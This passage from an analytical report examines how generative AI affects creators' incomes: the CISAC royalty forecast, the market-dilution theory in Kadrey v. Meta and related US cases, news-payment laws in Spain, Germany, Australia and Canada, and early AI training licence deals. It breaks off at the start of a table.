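In December 2024 CISAC, the international confederation of societies that collect royalties for songwriters and other creators, published a much-quoted forecast that AI puts 24% of music creators' revenue at risk by 2028 (*Global economic study shows human creators’ future at risk from generative AI*, 2024). The forecast was made by the consultancy PMP Strategy, whose *Study on the economic impact of Generative AI* (2024) puts the loss at €4 billion in 2028 and €10 billion over five years. Complete Music Update points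 out that "music creators" here means songwriters, so losses to recording artists would be additional.

PMP Strategy measures the loss against a world without generative AI, not against what songwriters earn today, and assumes that the law stays as it was. According to Fair Trade Music International's *Global economic study shows human creators’ future at risk from generative AI* (2024), the forecast counts both the money that developers don't pay for the works they train on and the income that songwriters lose when AI music replaces theirs.

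GEMA's *CISAC Global Collections Report 2025* (2025) gives record collections of €13.97 billion for 2024, up 6.6% on the year before, for music, film, drama, literature and visual art together. The forecast came out in 2024 and puts most of the predicted loss in later years, with 40% of it in 2028 alone, so this rise does not refute it.

Even the 2028 figure may not show whether the forecast was right. If collections kept growing by 6.6% a year, they would reach €18.0 billion in 2028, and a loss of 24% would leave €13.7 billion, slightly less than in 2024. The forecast therefore implies that collections will stay roughly flat. Continued growth would count against it, though songwriters could still argue that growth would have been faster without AI. For now, the forecast rests on assumptions about how many listeners and businesses will choose AI music, which 2024 royalties cannot test.

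### Paying for training when the loss comes from competition

Payment for training can replace some of an illustrator's lost income, but it won't bring back customers. Access to NovelAI's image generator started at $10 a month. If training fees raised that to $12, a customer choosing between the generator and a $50 commission would hardly notice. Goldberg and Lam suggest that copyright protection could limit the harm to human artists by making AI pictures more expensive to produce. For that to work, the fees would have to be a large part of the price, or so many copyright owners would have to refuse permission that the models became noticeably worse. A one-time training fee also adds nothing to the cost of making another picture, so a developer would have little reason to charge more for each one.

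It is also unclear whether training fees could cover the loss. PMP Strategy expects AI music services to earn about €4 billion in 2028, the same as the predicted loss to songwriters that year, so a 10% royalty would replace a tenth of the loss. Songwriters could get more if businesses that use AI music also paid. That music could be worth over €16 billion in 2028, according to Complete Music Update.

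The effect of payment on new work depends on whether developers pay for new pictures as well as old ones. Suppose a picture takes $80 worth of an illustrator's time and used to earn $100, and competition from AI cuts that to $70. A $500 payment for the illustrator's old pictures doesn't change the $10 loss on the next one. The illustrator has a financial reason to draw it only if developers will pay at least $10 for that picture too. Developers say that any single work is worth almost nothing to a model, and if that is true, they would probably agree to pay far less than $10.

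Rules that target the competition between human and AI work would have a more direct effect. Kim and colleagues suggest that platforms could show the two on separate pages, or limit how many pictures one person can upload. The stock-image company's ban on AI pictures of brands is a stronger rule of this kind. Such rules can protect human artists only on the site that adopts them, and they deprive buyers of AI pictures that many evidently wanted.

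## Kadrey v. Meta and the claim that AI output dilutes markets

The stock-image artists who worked without AI lost about 30% of their sales, but it isn't obvious that American copyright law recognizes a loss of that kind. That depends mainly on the fourth fair use factor, the effect of the copying on the copied work's potential market or value. The Supreme Court has called it the most important of the four. The factor rests on the usual incentive argument for copyright, so a judge applying it has to decide whether a particular incentive claim is true.

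It is settled law that lost sales count only if they come from substitution, meaning that people take the new work instead of the original. Sales that a novel loses because of a harsh review don't count, since people don't read the review instead of the novel. Judges also ask what would happen if everyone did what the defendant did, so a small developer can't excuse itself by pointing to its own model's low sales. Because fair use is a defence, the developer carries the burden of proof, although the copyright owner may first have to identify the markets at stake.

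Training a model on a novel could harm the novel's market in three ways. The model might reproduce enough of the text that people read it there for free. The developer might avoid a licence fee it would otherwise have paid. The third harm, called market dilution, is that the model might generate other novels that readers buy instead, even if none of them copies a sentence.

### The Copyright Office's theory

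The U.S. Copyright Office, which advises Congress on copyright, supported the dilution theory in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 3*, released as a pre-publication version in May 2025. According to the Authors Guild's *U.S. Copyright Office Releases Part 3 of AI Report*, the Office said the final version would not differ in substance.

The Office reasoned that the statute covers any effect on the potential market, not only the effect of copies. It argued that AI systems produce so much, so quickly, that they could dilute the market for works of the same kind as those in their training data. In its main example, if thousands of AI-written romances go on sale, human authors will probably sell fewer books, and readers will have more trouble finding their work. Musicians could lose income where streaming services pay them from a shared pool, because each play of an AI song leaves less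 for everyone else. The Office also counted imitation of an author's style as a form of market harm, although copyright doesn't protect style as such.

It acknowledged that this was "uncharted territory", and the evidence it cited was thin. Most of it came from comments by interested parties. The Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers Association complained of a "flood of trash". Universal Music Group said that AI songs were saturating an already crowded market, and had alleged in a lawsuit against the AI music company Suno that some of Suno's output had drawn over 2 million streams. The most concrete evidence was a criminal case against a musician whom prosecutors accused of fraudulently streaming thousands of AI-generated songs and collecting more than $10 million in royalties. Those royalties came out of other musicians' pay, but the harm came from fake streams, not from listeners choosing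 AI songs over other music. None of this evidence measures how many sales creators had lost to AI work that people wanted.

### What Judge Chhabria expected

Seven weeks later, Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California adopted much the same theory in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025). Thirteen authors, mostly famous fiction writers, had sued Meta for downloading their books from "shadow libraries" (websites that share pirated copies) and training its Llama language models on them. Both sides had asked for summary judgment, which a judge grants without a trial if the other side doesn't have enough evidence for a jury to find in its favour.

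Chhabria began by predicting that generative AI would weaken the human incentive to create, because it can fill a market with competing works in a tiny fraction of the time that people need to make them. He therefore thought that training without permission would be illegal in most cases. He thought readers would keep buying Agatha Christie's books, but that AI books could keep the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed. He expected AI to do more harm to the markets for news articles, gardening guides and typical romance and spy novels than to the market for memoirs, which people read because of who wrote them.

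Judge Vince Chhabria repeatedly asked at the hearing whether AI content could flood the market, according to Authors Alliance's *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now, but Court Leaves Door Open* (2025). The legal blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, in *Meta prevails on fair use in AI training in Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), classifies his statement that most training will be illegal as dicta, which are remarks that a judge didn't need to make to decide the case and that other courts don't have to follow.

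### Why the authors lost

The plaintiffs barely argued dilution, and their complaint never mentioned it. They argued instead that Llama could reproduce text from their books and that Meta's copying deprived them of licence fees. Chhabria called both arguments "clear losers". Neither side's expert got Llama to reproduce more than 50 words from any one book. If unpaid licence fees counted as market harm, the copyright owner would win the fourth fair use factor in every case, because anyone who copies without paying leaves a fee unpaid.

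Meta did offer evidence about sales. Its expert found that the release of Llama 3 in April 2024 had no discernible effect on sales of the authors' books, or of other books in Llama's training data, at least in the period shortly afterwards. The authors replied mainly that this was beside the point. They also referred briefly to a report by one of their own experts, which mentioned articles about AI-generated books appearing in large numbers on Amazon. Chhabria said the report raised more questions than it answered, and listed four things that were missing:

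- Whether Llama could write such books, or soon would. Another company's model might have written the books on Amazon, and a developer can configure a model so that it doesn't produce anything as long as a book.
- Whether the AI books competed with these authors' books. The authors had not analysed the market for Sarah Silverman's memoir, Matthew Klam's short stories or Rachel Louise Snyder's book on domestic violence.
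- How many sales the competition took, from which kinds of book, and whether the loss would grow as models improved.
- How the threat compared with the one the authors would face if developers couldn't copy their books.

Chhabria wrote that the right comparison is with a world in which language models exist but have not trained on copyrighted books. This shrinks the dilution claim considerably, because a model trained only on out-of-copyright books could still write romances, though presumably worse ones. Only the difference between that model's effect on book sales and the effect of one trained on copyrighted books is due to the copying.

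The plaintiffs argued that a judge could simply infer the harm. An appeals court had done that when the Internet Archive, a digital library, let people download complete copies of books for free. But that court had to infer only that some readers would take a free copy instead of paying. Chhabria would have had to infer that people could use Llama to write competing books, that people would do so, that readers would buy these books instead of human-written ones, that readers would buy them instead of the plaintiffs' books in particular, and that training on copyrighted work had made Llama meaningfully better at writing them. If each of these five inferences were 80% likely to be true and independent of the others, the probability that all five were true would be about a third.

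Judge Chhabria ruled for Meta but conceded that his conclusion might be "in significant tension with reality". The ruling binds only the thirteen authors who sued, because the case was not a class action.

Meta's evidence was weak too. The plaintiffs were mostly famous, and Chhabria expected AI to hurt famous authors least. The period studied was short, and people writing novels with AI in 2024 could easily have used another company's model. An expert would probably have found no effect on these books whether or not the dilution theory is right. Meta's evidence was enough only because the plaintiffs offered nothing against it. Chhabria said the question would have gone to a jury if they had presented any evidence that could support a verdict in their favour.

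Chhabria demanded less evidence for a forecast of his own. Meta argued that the public would suffer if developers had to pay for text, and seemed to imply that language models would stop developing. Chhabria called this nonsense, because developers would buy licences and publishers would gather the rights needed to sell them in bulk. He pointed out that Meta had been willing to pay for books. But Meta had also given up on licensing because it found the logistics too difficult, so its experience supports the developers' view of transaction costs as much as it supports his forecast.

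### Bartz v. Anthropic

Two days before Chhabria's ruling, Judge William Alsup of the same court also found that training on books was fair use, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. (Anthropic later settled the authors' separate claims about pirated copies.) Alsup rejected the dilution argument. He compared it to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to an "explosion of competing works", and held that the Copyright Act isn't concerned with this kind of displacement.

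Chhabria thought this was a poor comparison, because a teacher doesn't create a product that lets one person generate countless books. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) notes that the two judges also differed on how piracy affects fair use, but their disagreement about dilution matters more for the study of incentives. A perfect study showing that AI novels halved the authors' sales could have decided the case under Chhabria's reasoning but would have made no difference under Alsup's.

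### Is competition without copying a harm that copyright should prevent?

*The Fatal Failures of the Copyright Office's Report on AI*, by the advocacy group Public Knowledge, argues that the dilution theory would make copyright regulate competition instead of copying. Students in a creative writing class read novels and may later publish novels that compete with them. Digital cameras let amateurs license pictures to news organizations, and Apple's GarageBand lets them record songs at home. All of these brought more works to market, and copyright has never protected creators from that. The group quotes Professor Edward Lee's warning that dilution would give copyright owners a "general monopoly against competition" from works that don't infringe.

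In December 2026, Wayne Brough of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made a related argument in *Market Dilution or Market Delusion*. Brough emphasizes that fair use has let copyright adapt to new technology. He cites the Supreme Court's 1984 decision to allow home video recorders even though people could use them to infringe, which he says benefited both consumers and creators. The example is less reassuring because the same machines supplied India's pirate video parlours in the years when producers there began making fewer films.

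On the other side, the Authors Guild (2025) said that Meta had won on procedural grounds, and that Chhabria had explained how Llama would "almost certainly" reduce the value of authors' books and their incentive to write new ones. That overstates his view of Llama, since he called harm to book sales "possible, even likely". His own argument is the best one the defenders have. If someone buys an AI-written romance instead of one by a human author, that author loses a sale just as if the reader had downloaded a pirated copy. Indirect substitution of this kind rarely mattered in earlier cases because the copier had made a single rival work, whereas a language model can produce millions.

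Unlike AI training, the examples in Public Knowledge's comparisons don't involve copying. Nobody has to copy photographs to build a camera, and a student who reads a borrowed novel hasn't made a copy of it. Authors could claim dilution only against someone who had copied their work without permission, so the theory wouldn't give copyright owners power over competitors in general. Meta cited older cases in which judges let companies copy the code of game consoles to sell compatible games. Chhabria answered that those games didn't benefit from any creative expression in the code, whereas language models write better books because they train on well-written ones.

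The critics' argument about causation is stronger. If Meta had left Silverman's memoir out of its training data, Llama would have written comic memoirs just as well. Almost all the harm to any one book comes from the copying of other books. A judge can get around this by asking what would happen if everyone copied, but then an author could win because of a loss that the copying of their own book barely caused. The theory also leaves out some of the people with the most to lose. The next Agatha Christie may not have published anything yet, in which case Meta hasn't copied their work and they can't sue.

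The dispute is also about what copyright is for. Chhabria wrote that the law's main purpose is to preserve the incentive for human beings to create. He also quoted the Supreme Court's view that copyright's goal is broad public availability of literature, music and the other arts. A market full of AI novels that people enjoy could make literature widely available without preserving the incentive for people to write it. The economic case for copyright concerns whether works get made, so it gives no reason to prefer human authors as long as readers still get books they value. Anyone who wants to protect human authorship for its own sake needs a different argument, which evidence about lost sales can't provide.

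### The Justice Department's filing

On 1 September 2026 the US Justice Department sided with the critics, filing a statement of interest in the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI that urged Judge Sidney Stein to find that training is fair use. The journalist Andrew Albanese (2026) reports in *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief* that the Department called Chhabria's theory "deeply flawed" and argued that harm from a model's future outputs isn't relevant to fair use. The Department also said that the contrary view of the head of the Copyright Office deserved no deference. Fischer and Flynn (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the filing surprised key government agencies.

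The Department made its own claims about incentives. It predicted that only the largest technology companies would be able to afford licences, leaving them with an oligopoly, and that paying would put American developers at a disadvantage against rivals in countries that don't consistently respect American intellectual property. The first prediction depends on how much licences would cost, and the Department took no position on whether a licensing regime was financially or logistically feasible. It also wrote that the benefits of training "far outweigh any competitive harm", according to ABC News' *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case* (2026). The New York Times replied with its own forecast, that letting companies take content without paying would undermine the human work that society depends on and "which AI needs to function".

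Judge Stein can reject the filing's argument. The case was still pending in November 2026, and it could test the dilution claim better than *Kadrey* did. Chhabria thought news was especially vulnerable to dilution, because people reading about an event mostly want a clear and accurate account and care less about who wrote it. The Times has emphasized that OpenAI used its journalism to build products that replace it. Book publishers have also made dilution central to two newer lawsuits, against Meta and Google.

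### The ROSS appeal

On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit ruled in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* that ROSS's training of its AI was not fair use. R Street Institute calls the decision the first by a federal appeals court on AI training. ROSS was a startup whose AI answered lawyers' questions with passages from judicial opinions. Contractors wrote about 25,000 memos to train it, and took many of the questions in them from headnotes in Westlaw, a legal research service owned by Thomson Reuters. Headnotes are short statements by Thomson Reuters editors of the points of law in an opinion. The trial judge found that the memos had copied 2,243 headnotes.

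ROSS ran advertisements comparing itself to Westlaw and charged similar prices, and some law firms switched. The appeals court held that ROSS's use of the headnotes wasn't fair because ROSS had used them for a very similar purpose and aspired to compete directly with Westlaw.

Users of ROSS saw only passages from judicial opinions, in which Thomson Reuters claimed no copyright, and ROSS still lost. The decision doesn't fit a rule that developers are safe whenever their output copies nothing protected. But it doesn't endorse the dilution theory either. ROSS's system didn't generate text, and Westlaw faced one rival product rather than a large number of new works. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reported that the judges stressed that this was not a generative AI case, and that copyright lawyers expected the reach of the judges' reasoning to come up almost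 immediately in other lawsuits.

Shortly before the ruling, ROSS had drawn the court's attention to the Justice Department's filing. Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross* reports that Thomson Reuters answered that the filing didn't support ROSS's defence. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* describes the hearing in June, where Thomson Reuters had stressed the question of who must prove market harm and the judges wondered whether it should be central to the analysis at all. That question mattered a great deal in *Kadrey*, where Meta had the burden of proof, met it with a modest study of sales, and won because the authors had no study of their own.

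These rulings have done little to test whether AI output dilutes markets. Alsup's reasoning required no evidence of dilution, ROSS's product wasn't generative, and only Meta offered data in *Kadrey*.

### A test for romance novels

Romance fiction would be a good genre for a proper test of the dilution claim. The Copyright Office and Chhabria both used it as an example, and AI-written romances can reach readers easily because authors can self-publish. A study would need to measure how many sales AI romances take from human authors, and how much of that loss is due to training on copyrighted books.

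An online bookshop could measure the lost sales with an experiment. It would choose customers at random and, for six months, hide from half of them any romance containing a substantial amount of AI text. If that half buys more human-written romances than the other half, the difference is the number of sales that AI romances displace. If both halves buy the same number, AI romances are adding to the market.

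The shop would record each customer's purchases, the prices, and how much they read under any subscription. Subscriptions matter because an author paid from a shared pool can earn less even if people read that author as much as before. The study would also analyse bestselling and lesser-known authors separately, since Chhabria expected most of the harm to fall on lesser-known authors.

Researchers would have to identify the AI books with detection software, which makes mistakes. They could measure its error rate by running it on novels published before 2020, which should all be classified as human, and on novels they had a model write. Mistakes would make displacement look smaller than it is, because customers in the first group would still see some AI books and would not see some human ones.

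The number of customers needed in each group is roughly 16*σ*²/*δ*², where *δ* is the smallest difference in average purchases worth detecting and *σ* is the standard deviation of purchases across customers. Romance readers differ a lot in how much they buy. If the average customer buys 6 romances in six months and *σ* is 12, then detecting a 10% difference (0.6 books) takes 16 × 144/0.36 = 6,400 customers per group. Detecting a 2% difference takes 160,000 per group, which a large bookshop could also manage.

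To measure the effect of the copying, researchers would need to train one model on a large collection of text and another on the same collection with the copyrighted books replaced by something else. Writers would use both models to produce romances, with the same instructions and the same amount of editing, and the shop would sell them without revealing which model was used for each. If AI romances cut human authors' sales by 10%, and novels from the second model sell 70% as well as those from the first, then human authors would have lost about 7% of their sales even without the copying. The copying would account for the remaining 3 percentage points. This assumes that the sales lost by human authors rise in proportion to the sales of AI novels.

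The law doesn't specify how large the effect on the market has to be. The Supreme Court's test refers to a "substantially adverse impact", and Chhabria said that authors have to win the fourth factor decisively when the use is as transformative as training a language model. One way to choose a threshold is to estimate how much less authors would write if they earned less. If novelists reacted to lost income as Indian film producers did, with an elasticity of 0.5 to 0.7, a 10% loss of income would mean 5% to 7% fewer new romances by human authors, and a 2% loss would mean 1% to 1.4% fewer. Novelists may well react less, since many write partly for pleasure.

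On these figures, a loss of 10% or more among lesser-known authors would be substantial by most standards if the copying caused it. A loss below 2% would be hard to describe as undermining anybody's incentive to write. In the example, the authors would seem to win if a court counted the total loss of 10%, but the case would be in doubt if it counted only the 3 points due to copying. Chhabria's choice of counterfactual implies using the smaller figure.

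The experiment's estimate would be a minimum because it would miss some slower effects. Authors who have already cut their prices because of AI rivals would charge both groups the lower price, and authors who have given up writing would have no new books for either group to buy.

A bookshop might also refuse to take part. Researchers with only its sales records could compare kinds of romance that attracted many AI books with kinds that attracted few, as Goldberg and Lam did with search terms for stock pictures. This evidence would be weaker, because people who publish AI novels probably choose kinds that are already growing, and that growth would hide some of the harm. It could still be enough to get a case to a jury if the plaintiffs wrote those kinds of romance.

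## Laws in Spain, Germany, Australia and Canada that made platforms pay for news

In *Kadrey*, Judge Chhabria predicted that if developers had to pay for text, publishers would gather the rights and sell licences. Germany, Spain, Australia and Canada had already tried something similar with news. Between 2013 and 2023, each passed a law that gave publishers a claim to payment from online platforms, which show headlines and excerpts from news stories with links to the full text. The resulting payments ranged from nothing to more than A$200 million a year.

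Publishers complained that people read the excerpts without clicking, and platforms replied that their links brought readers. Both happen, and the balance between them affects the price. A newspaper that gains more readers from a link than it loses to the excerpt would rather have the link without payment than not have it.

### Spain's compulsory fee

From January 2015, Spanish law required websites that posted links with excerpts to pay the publishers, who could not waive the fee. Calzada and Gil (2016), in *What Do News Aggregators Do?*, explain that the ban on waivers was meant to stop publishers from undercutting one another. If the fee had been voluntary, one newspaper could have made an exclusive deal with Google and put its rivals at a disadvantage. AEDE, an association of newspaper publishers, had lobbied for the fee, while another publishers' association opposed it.

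Google News, which collects headlines and excerpts from many outlets, carried no advertising. Google said the fee would make the service unprofitable and closed the Spanish edition on 16 December 2014, so Spanish publishers received no fees from Google News. Several smaller aggregators also closed.

Calzada and Gil compared visits to 46 Spanish news sites with visits to 30 French ones. In their 2016 draft, visits to the Spanish sites fell by 11% after the closure. The published version of *What Do News Aggregators Do?* reports a fall of 8% to 14%, and signs that advertising revenue fell too. In the draft, visits fell by 13% at the smaller, lower-ranked half of the outlets and by 8% at the rest. They fell by 17% at sports sites and by 26% at Catalan-language newspapers.

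*The Impact of Aggregators on Internet News Consumption* (Athey, Mobius and Pal, 2021) uses browsing records from Microsoft products to compare 2,317 people who had used Google News with 2,317 who hadn't. The people in each pair read similar amounts and kinds of news after Google News closed in Spain. They therefore probably had similar tastes, so a difference in their reading before the closure shows the effect of the service. Before the closure, the Google News users viewed about 10% more pages on publishers' sites.

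Almost all of that difference came from outlets outside the 20 largest. When Google News closed, those smaller outlets lost about 23% of the page views they had been getting from its users, while the 20 largest had no measurable loss. These users mainly read less breaking news, hard news and stories that their favourite outlets covered poorly.

Athey and colleagues describe their result as almost identical in size to Calzada and Gil's, but their percentage applies only to people who used Google News, while Calzada and Gil's applies to everybody who visited a news site. If Google News users accounted for 30% of page views, a 10% fall in their page views would cut the total by only 3%.

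The studies also conflict on whether readers went straight to publishers' sites more often after the closure. Athey and colleagues found that Google News users did. Calzada and Gil found that direct visits fell by 14%, slightly more than visits from search engines. The attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* that winter sent French readers to the news, which may have lowered Spanish traffic relative to French traffic, although Calzada and Gil adjusted for that in some of their estimates. Small outlets very probably lost readers because of the closure, but the loss to the industry as a whole may have been well below 8% to 14%.

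The big newspapers seem to have lost little. After the closure, Google News users read fewer of their articles but visited their home pages more often, and home pages earn a large share of advertising revenue. Even so, AEDE soon urged the government to find a solution with Google, and some of its large members said they would give up the payment. Google News reopened in Spain in June 2022, after Spain changed its law to let each publisher negotiate for itself.

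### Germany's waivable right

Germany's law, which took effect in August 2013, let publishers charge search engines and aggregators for showing more than headlines and brief excerpts. The parties had to negotiate the fee, so a publisher could agree to charge nothing. VG Media, a consortium of more than 200 publishers, sued Google in June 2014 for using their material without paying.

In October, Google announced that publishers would have to give up payment if they wanted their entries to appear with full excerpts and pictures. VG Media's members refused, and on 23 October Google removed the excerpts and pictures from their entries. On 5 November, Axel Springer, one of Germany's largest publishers, gave Google a free licence, as did other members of VG Media.

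Axel Springer's chief executive said that the bare links had reduced its traffic by nearly 40%. The company was publicly accusing Google of abusing its power, so it had a reason to stress the damage. In their published study, Calzada and Gil estimate that visits to Axel Springer's sites fell by 8%, and they find no significant change across all the outlets that did not opt in. Peukert reports that outlets that opted in gained 8%, but the 8% in Calzada and Gil's study is Axel Springer's loss while it stayed out.

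According to Athey and colleagues, Google was the only aggregator to receive a free licence, and smaller German services such as GMX, Web.de and T-Online cut back or closed their aggregators. The US Justice Department has predicted that paying for training data would favour the largest developers. Germany's right to payment did favour the largest aggregator. Publishers waived the fee for Google because they needed Google and didn't need services such as GMX, so its advantage didn't come from being able to afford the fee.

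Belgium and France had seen similar outcomes without a new law. Belgian publishers won in court against Google News, then asked to be linked again, and settled in 2012. French publishers dropped their demand for a link fee in 2013, when Google set up a €60 million fund for digital publishing.

### Australia's threat of arbitration

Australia's News Media Bargaining Code, in force from March 2021, let a government minister designate platforms. A designated platform would have to negotiate with registered news businesses, and if they couldn't agree, an arbitrator would pick one side's final offer. The arbitrator couldn't choose an amount in between, so each side had reason to make a moderate offer. If the arbitrator thought A$6 million was fair, a publisher that asked for A$20 million would lose to a platform that offered A$3 million.

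No minister ever designated a platform under Australia's law. Before deciding, the minister had to consider how much the platform already contributed through private deals, so Google and Meta could avoid arbitration by signing them. Both had fought the law while it was being drafted. Meta temporarily removed news from Facebook, and Google suggested it might leave Australia. The Australian Treasury's review of the first year, *News Media and Digital Platforms Mandatory Bargaining Code* (2022), counted 23 deals by Google and 13 by Meta, and judged it highly unlikely that the companies would have made them without the code.

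The terms of the deals are secret. The Australian Treasury's consultation paper *News Bargaining Incentive* (2025) repeats reports that the deals were worth A$200 million to A$250 million a year, including about A$70 million from Meta, but says that nobody can verify these figures. Rod Sims, a former head of Australia's competition regulator, wrote in a Guardian column that the total since 2021 was around A$1 billion.

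The platforms chose whom to pay. Meta refused to pay the public broadcaster SBS and The Conversation, saying its budget was limited, though both had deals with Google. The commercial radio industry's association told the review that 90% of its networks had no deal with Google and 95% had none with Meta. Small publishers did better when they bargained together. Country Press Australia bargained with both companies for its members, and a charitable foundation negotiated with Google for 24 small publishers.

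Publishers with deals gave the review examples of new journalism. The ABC, another public broadcaster, had filled 57 regional positions. Guardian Australia had added more than 40 journalists, though it said the deals had not directly caused all of the hiring and had partly let it make planned investments sooner. These reports come from recipients who wanted the code to continue, and nobody compared the recipients with similar outlets that got no money. The code let publishers spend the money on anything. The Treasury defended this by arguing that repaying debt might help a newspaper survive.

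Meta announced in 2024 that it would not renew its deals, saying "people don't come to Facebook for news and political content". Google renewed many of its deals, according to The Daily Aus' *Tech giants face new News Bargaining Incentive levy*. The code applied only to platforms that carried news, so Meta could escape arbitration by removing news, as it had done in Canada. Designation would also have hurt some publishers. Several had told the Treasury review that existing deals had clauses that would end them if the minister designated the platform.

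### Australia's charge on advertising revenue

In August 2026 Australia passed a law that applies whether or not a platform carries news. According to KPMG's *Australia* (2026), large social media and search companies must pay a charge of 2.75% of their Australian digital advertising revenue from those services. They can subtract from the charge 150% of what they pay news businesses, or 200% if the business is small or medium-sized. They need deals with at least eight news groups, and no single group can account for more than a quarter of the charge.

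A platform with A$2 billion of such revenue would owe A$55 million. It could cancel the whole charge by paying about A$37 million to large publishers, or A$27.5 million to small ones. A platform therefore saves money by signing deals, even if news is worth nothing to it.

If platforms pay the charge instead, the money goes to publishers, mostly in proportion to how many editorial workers they employ, and publishers have to keep those numbers up for the following year. This is closer to an incentive for new work than anything in the 2021 code, because a publisher that hires another reporter gets a larger share. But the money comes only from platforms that choose not to sign enough deals, and the deals don't require publishers to keep up their staffing. In a 2026 analysis for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS), Julie Eisenberg argues that power "hasn't really shifted", since platforms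 still decide whether to pick partners or pay into the fund.

### Canada's fund and Meta's news ban

Canada's Online News Act of 2023 followed the Australian model of bargaining backed by arbitration. Like the Australian code, it covered only platforms that made news available. In August 2023, Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram for Canadian users, and the block was still in place in 2026.

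Google also threatened to remove Canadian news from its search engine, but in November 2023 it agreed to pay C$100 million a year, rising with inflation, into a single fund for news outlets. In return, the government exempted Google from bargaining with outlets individually. Google therefore knew its total bill in advance and didn't have to accept that any particular story or link had a price.

The Media Ecosystem Observatory, a Canadian research group, found that in the year after Meta's ban, Canadian news outlets lost about 85% of their engagement on Facebook and Instagram and did not make it up on other social networks. Engagement means likes, comments and shares, so the figure doesn't measure visits to the outlets' own sites or their income. But small local outlets that relied on Facebook to reach readers probably lost some of that reach, which their share of Google's money was not designed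 to replace.

### What decided whether platforms paid

| Platform | Cheapest way to avoid paying | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Google in Spain | Close a service that carried no advertising | No payment for Google News |
| Google in Germany | Show bare links until publishers waived the fee | Free licences |
| Google in Australia | Remove news from its search engine, or leave | Perhaps A$130–180 million a year |
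| Meta in Australia | Remove news from Facebook | About A$70 million a year, until it declined to renew |
| Google in Canada | Remove news from its search engine | C$100 million a year |
| Meta in Canada | Remove news from Facebook and Instagram | No payment |

Google paid large sums where avoiding payment would have damaged its search engine, which earns most of its advertising revenue. Meta's deals in Australia are harder to explain this way, because it had shown in 2021 that it could remove news. It may have thought then that news was worth keeping, or that the government would respond to its removal with something worse.

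A simple bargaining example fits most of the table. Suppose a newspaper earns $100,000 a year from readers whom Google sends, and Google earns $20,000 from showing the newspaper's stories. Google would pay up to $20,000 to show the stories and the newspaper would pay up to $100,000 to stay listed, so both gain from a free licence, which German publishers ended up granting. If a law fixes the fee at $30,000, as Spain's law might have done, Google closes the service and the newspaper loses $100,000. If refusing a deal would cost Google another $200,000, through an arbitrator's award or a charge on its revenue, it will pay up to $220,000.

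The payment in this example depends on the penalty and hardly at all on what the news is worth to Google. The Australian deals are therefore poor evidence of the market value of journalism, though they do show that companies will pay to avoid a larger cost.

Publishers' ability to act together also mattered. A German publisher that held out risked losing readers to rivals that had granted free licences. Spain tried to solve this by banning free licences, which kept publishers united, but Google found no price acceptable.

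### How AI training differs

A newspaper gets no readers from a model that has trained on its archive. In the example, the lowest price it would accept rises from −$100,000 to about zero, or higher if it expects the model to draw readers away. A newspaper that refuses a licence loses only the fee, so a developer can't win free licences by withholding traffic, as Google did in Germany.

AI developers also have a stronger bargaining position than search engines because they can more easily substitute one work for another. People who search for a particular event want coverage of that event, so a search engine without Australian news would be a worse product in Australia. A developer that can't license one crime novel can train on a different one, so most individual authors have little bargaining power. A collecting society or a large publisher has more, because it can withhold thousands of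 works at once. Some news publishers have already licensed their text to AI firms without a law like Australia's.

Unlike platforms, developers can also avoid a rule that applies only where the copying happens, by training a model in another country and selling it everywhere. They can avoid a rule that applies only to works actually used by omitting one country's work, as Meta omitted Canadian news. Australia's new charge prevents both kinds of avoidance for search and social media because it applies to revenue from Australian users, but such a charge is no longer a price for using any particular work.

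In most countries, no arbitrator can set the price of training data if the parties disagree, and copyright owners have to sue instead. Where the law clearly requires permission, the threat of damages or a court order to stop may put more pressure on a developer than arbitration would. But lawsuits mainly help owners who can afford them, and in the United States the outcome is uncertain until judges settle how fair use applies.

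When an AI system answers questions from live web pages and cites them, the situation is again similar to news links. Peukert compares it to Google News and describes an early study by Duch-Brown and colleagues, which found that traffic to American news sites stayed stable relative to European ones after Google introduced AI summaries in its American search results. Visits and page views rose when ChatGPT began to include links, though people looked at fewer pages per visit. Peukert thinks it is too early for strong conclusions. If newspapers come to get many of their readers from such links, refusing them will again mean losing those readers, and publishers may end up granting free licences as they did in Germany.

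According to Johnson Winter Slattery's *Changes to Australia's news media bargaining laws* (2026), a search engine that merely uses a language model to summarize results remains subject to the charge under Australia's new law, but a service that relies solely or primarily on language models does not count as a search service. Google therefore has a reason to pay Australian publishers for news that appears in its search summaries, while a company whose only product is a chatbot has none under this law.

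## Licences and settlements for AI training since 2023

German publishers ended up licensing Google for free, but since 2023 some AI developers have signed contracts to pay copyright owners. Supporters of a permission rule cite these contracts as proof that a market will form. The Copyright Alliance, which lobbies for American copyright owners, lists examples in *AI Licensing* (2025) of what it calls "robust and expanding licensing markets". Its chief executive, Keith Kupferschmid, argues in *AI Licensing Isn't the Enemy of AI Innovation, It's the Backbone* (2026) that AI progress depends on licensing. President Trump took the opposite view in 2025, saying that paying for every article and book is "not doable" (quoted in Jurcys and Fenwick's *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, 2026).

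A licensing market for AI training already exists if any payment from an AI company to a copyright owner counts. Payments that developers made because they needed permission to train are much harder to find.

### How many deals, and how much money

Nobody keeps an official register, and published counts vary widely. The British government counted about 14 major deals in 2024, all with the same four American companies. Jurcys and Fenwick put the total at about 280 in April 2026, but their source is a page from CREATe, a British copyright research centre, dated February 2025, so it isn't clear which date the number applies to. Rob Kelly, a media analyst who once ran a magazine publisher's licensing business, had logged 99 deals by September 2026, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026).

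The counts of 14, 99 and 280 probably differ mostly in what they include. A list can cover only major news publishers or also music, photographs and data, and the Copyright Alliance's list includes partnerships and collective schemes as well as licences. The three counts therefore don't form a single time series, although the number of deals has clearly grown.

According to the European Parliament's study, the deals were worth "at least $300mn" by September 2025. The largest contracts with a known price suggest that this figure was too low.

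| Type of work | Seller and buyer | Value |
|---|---|---|
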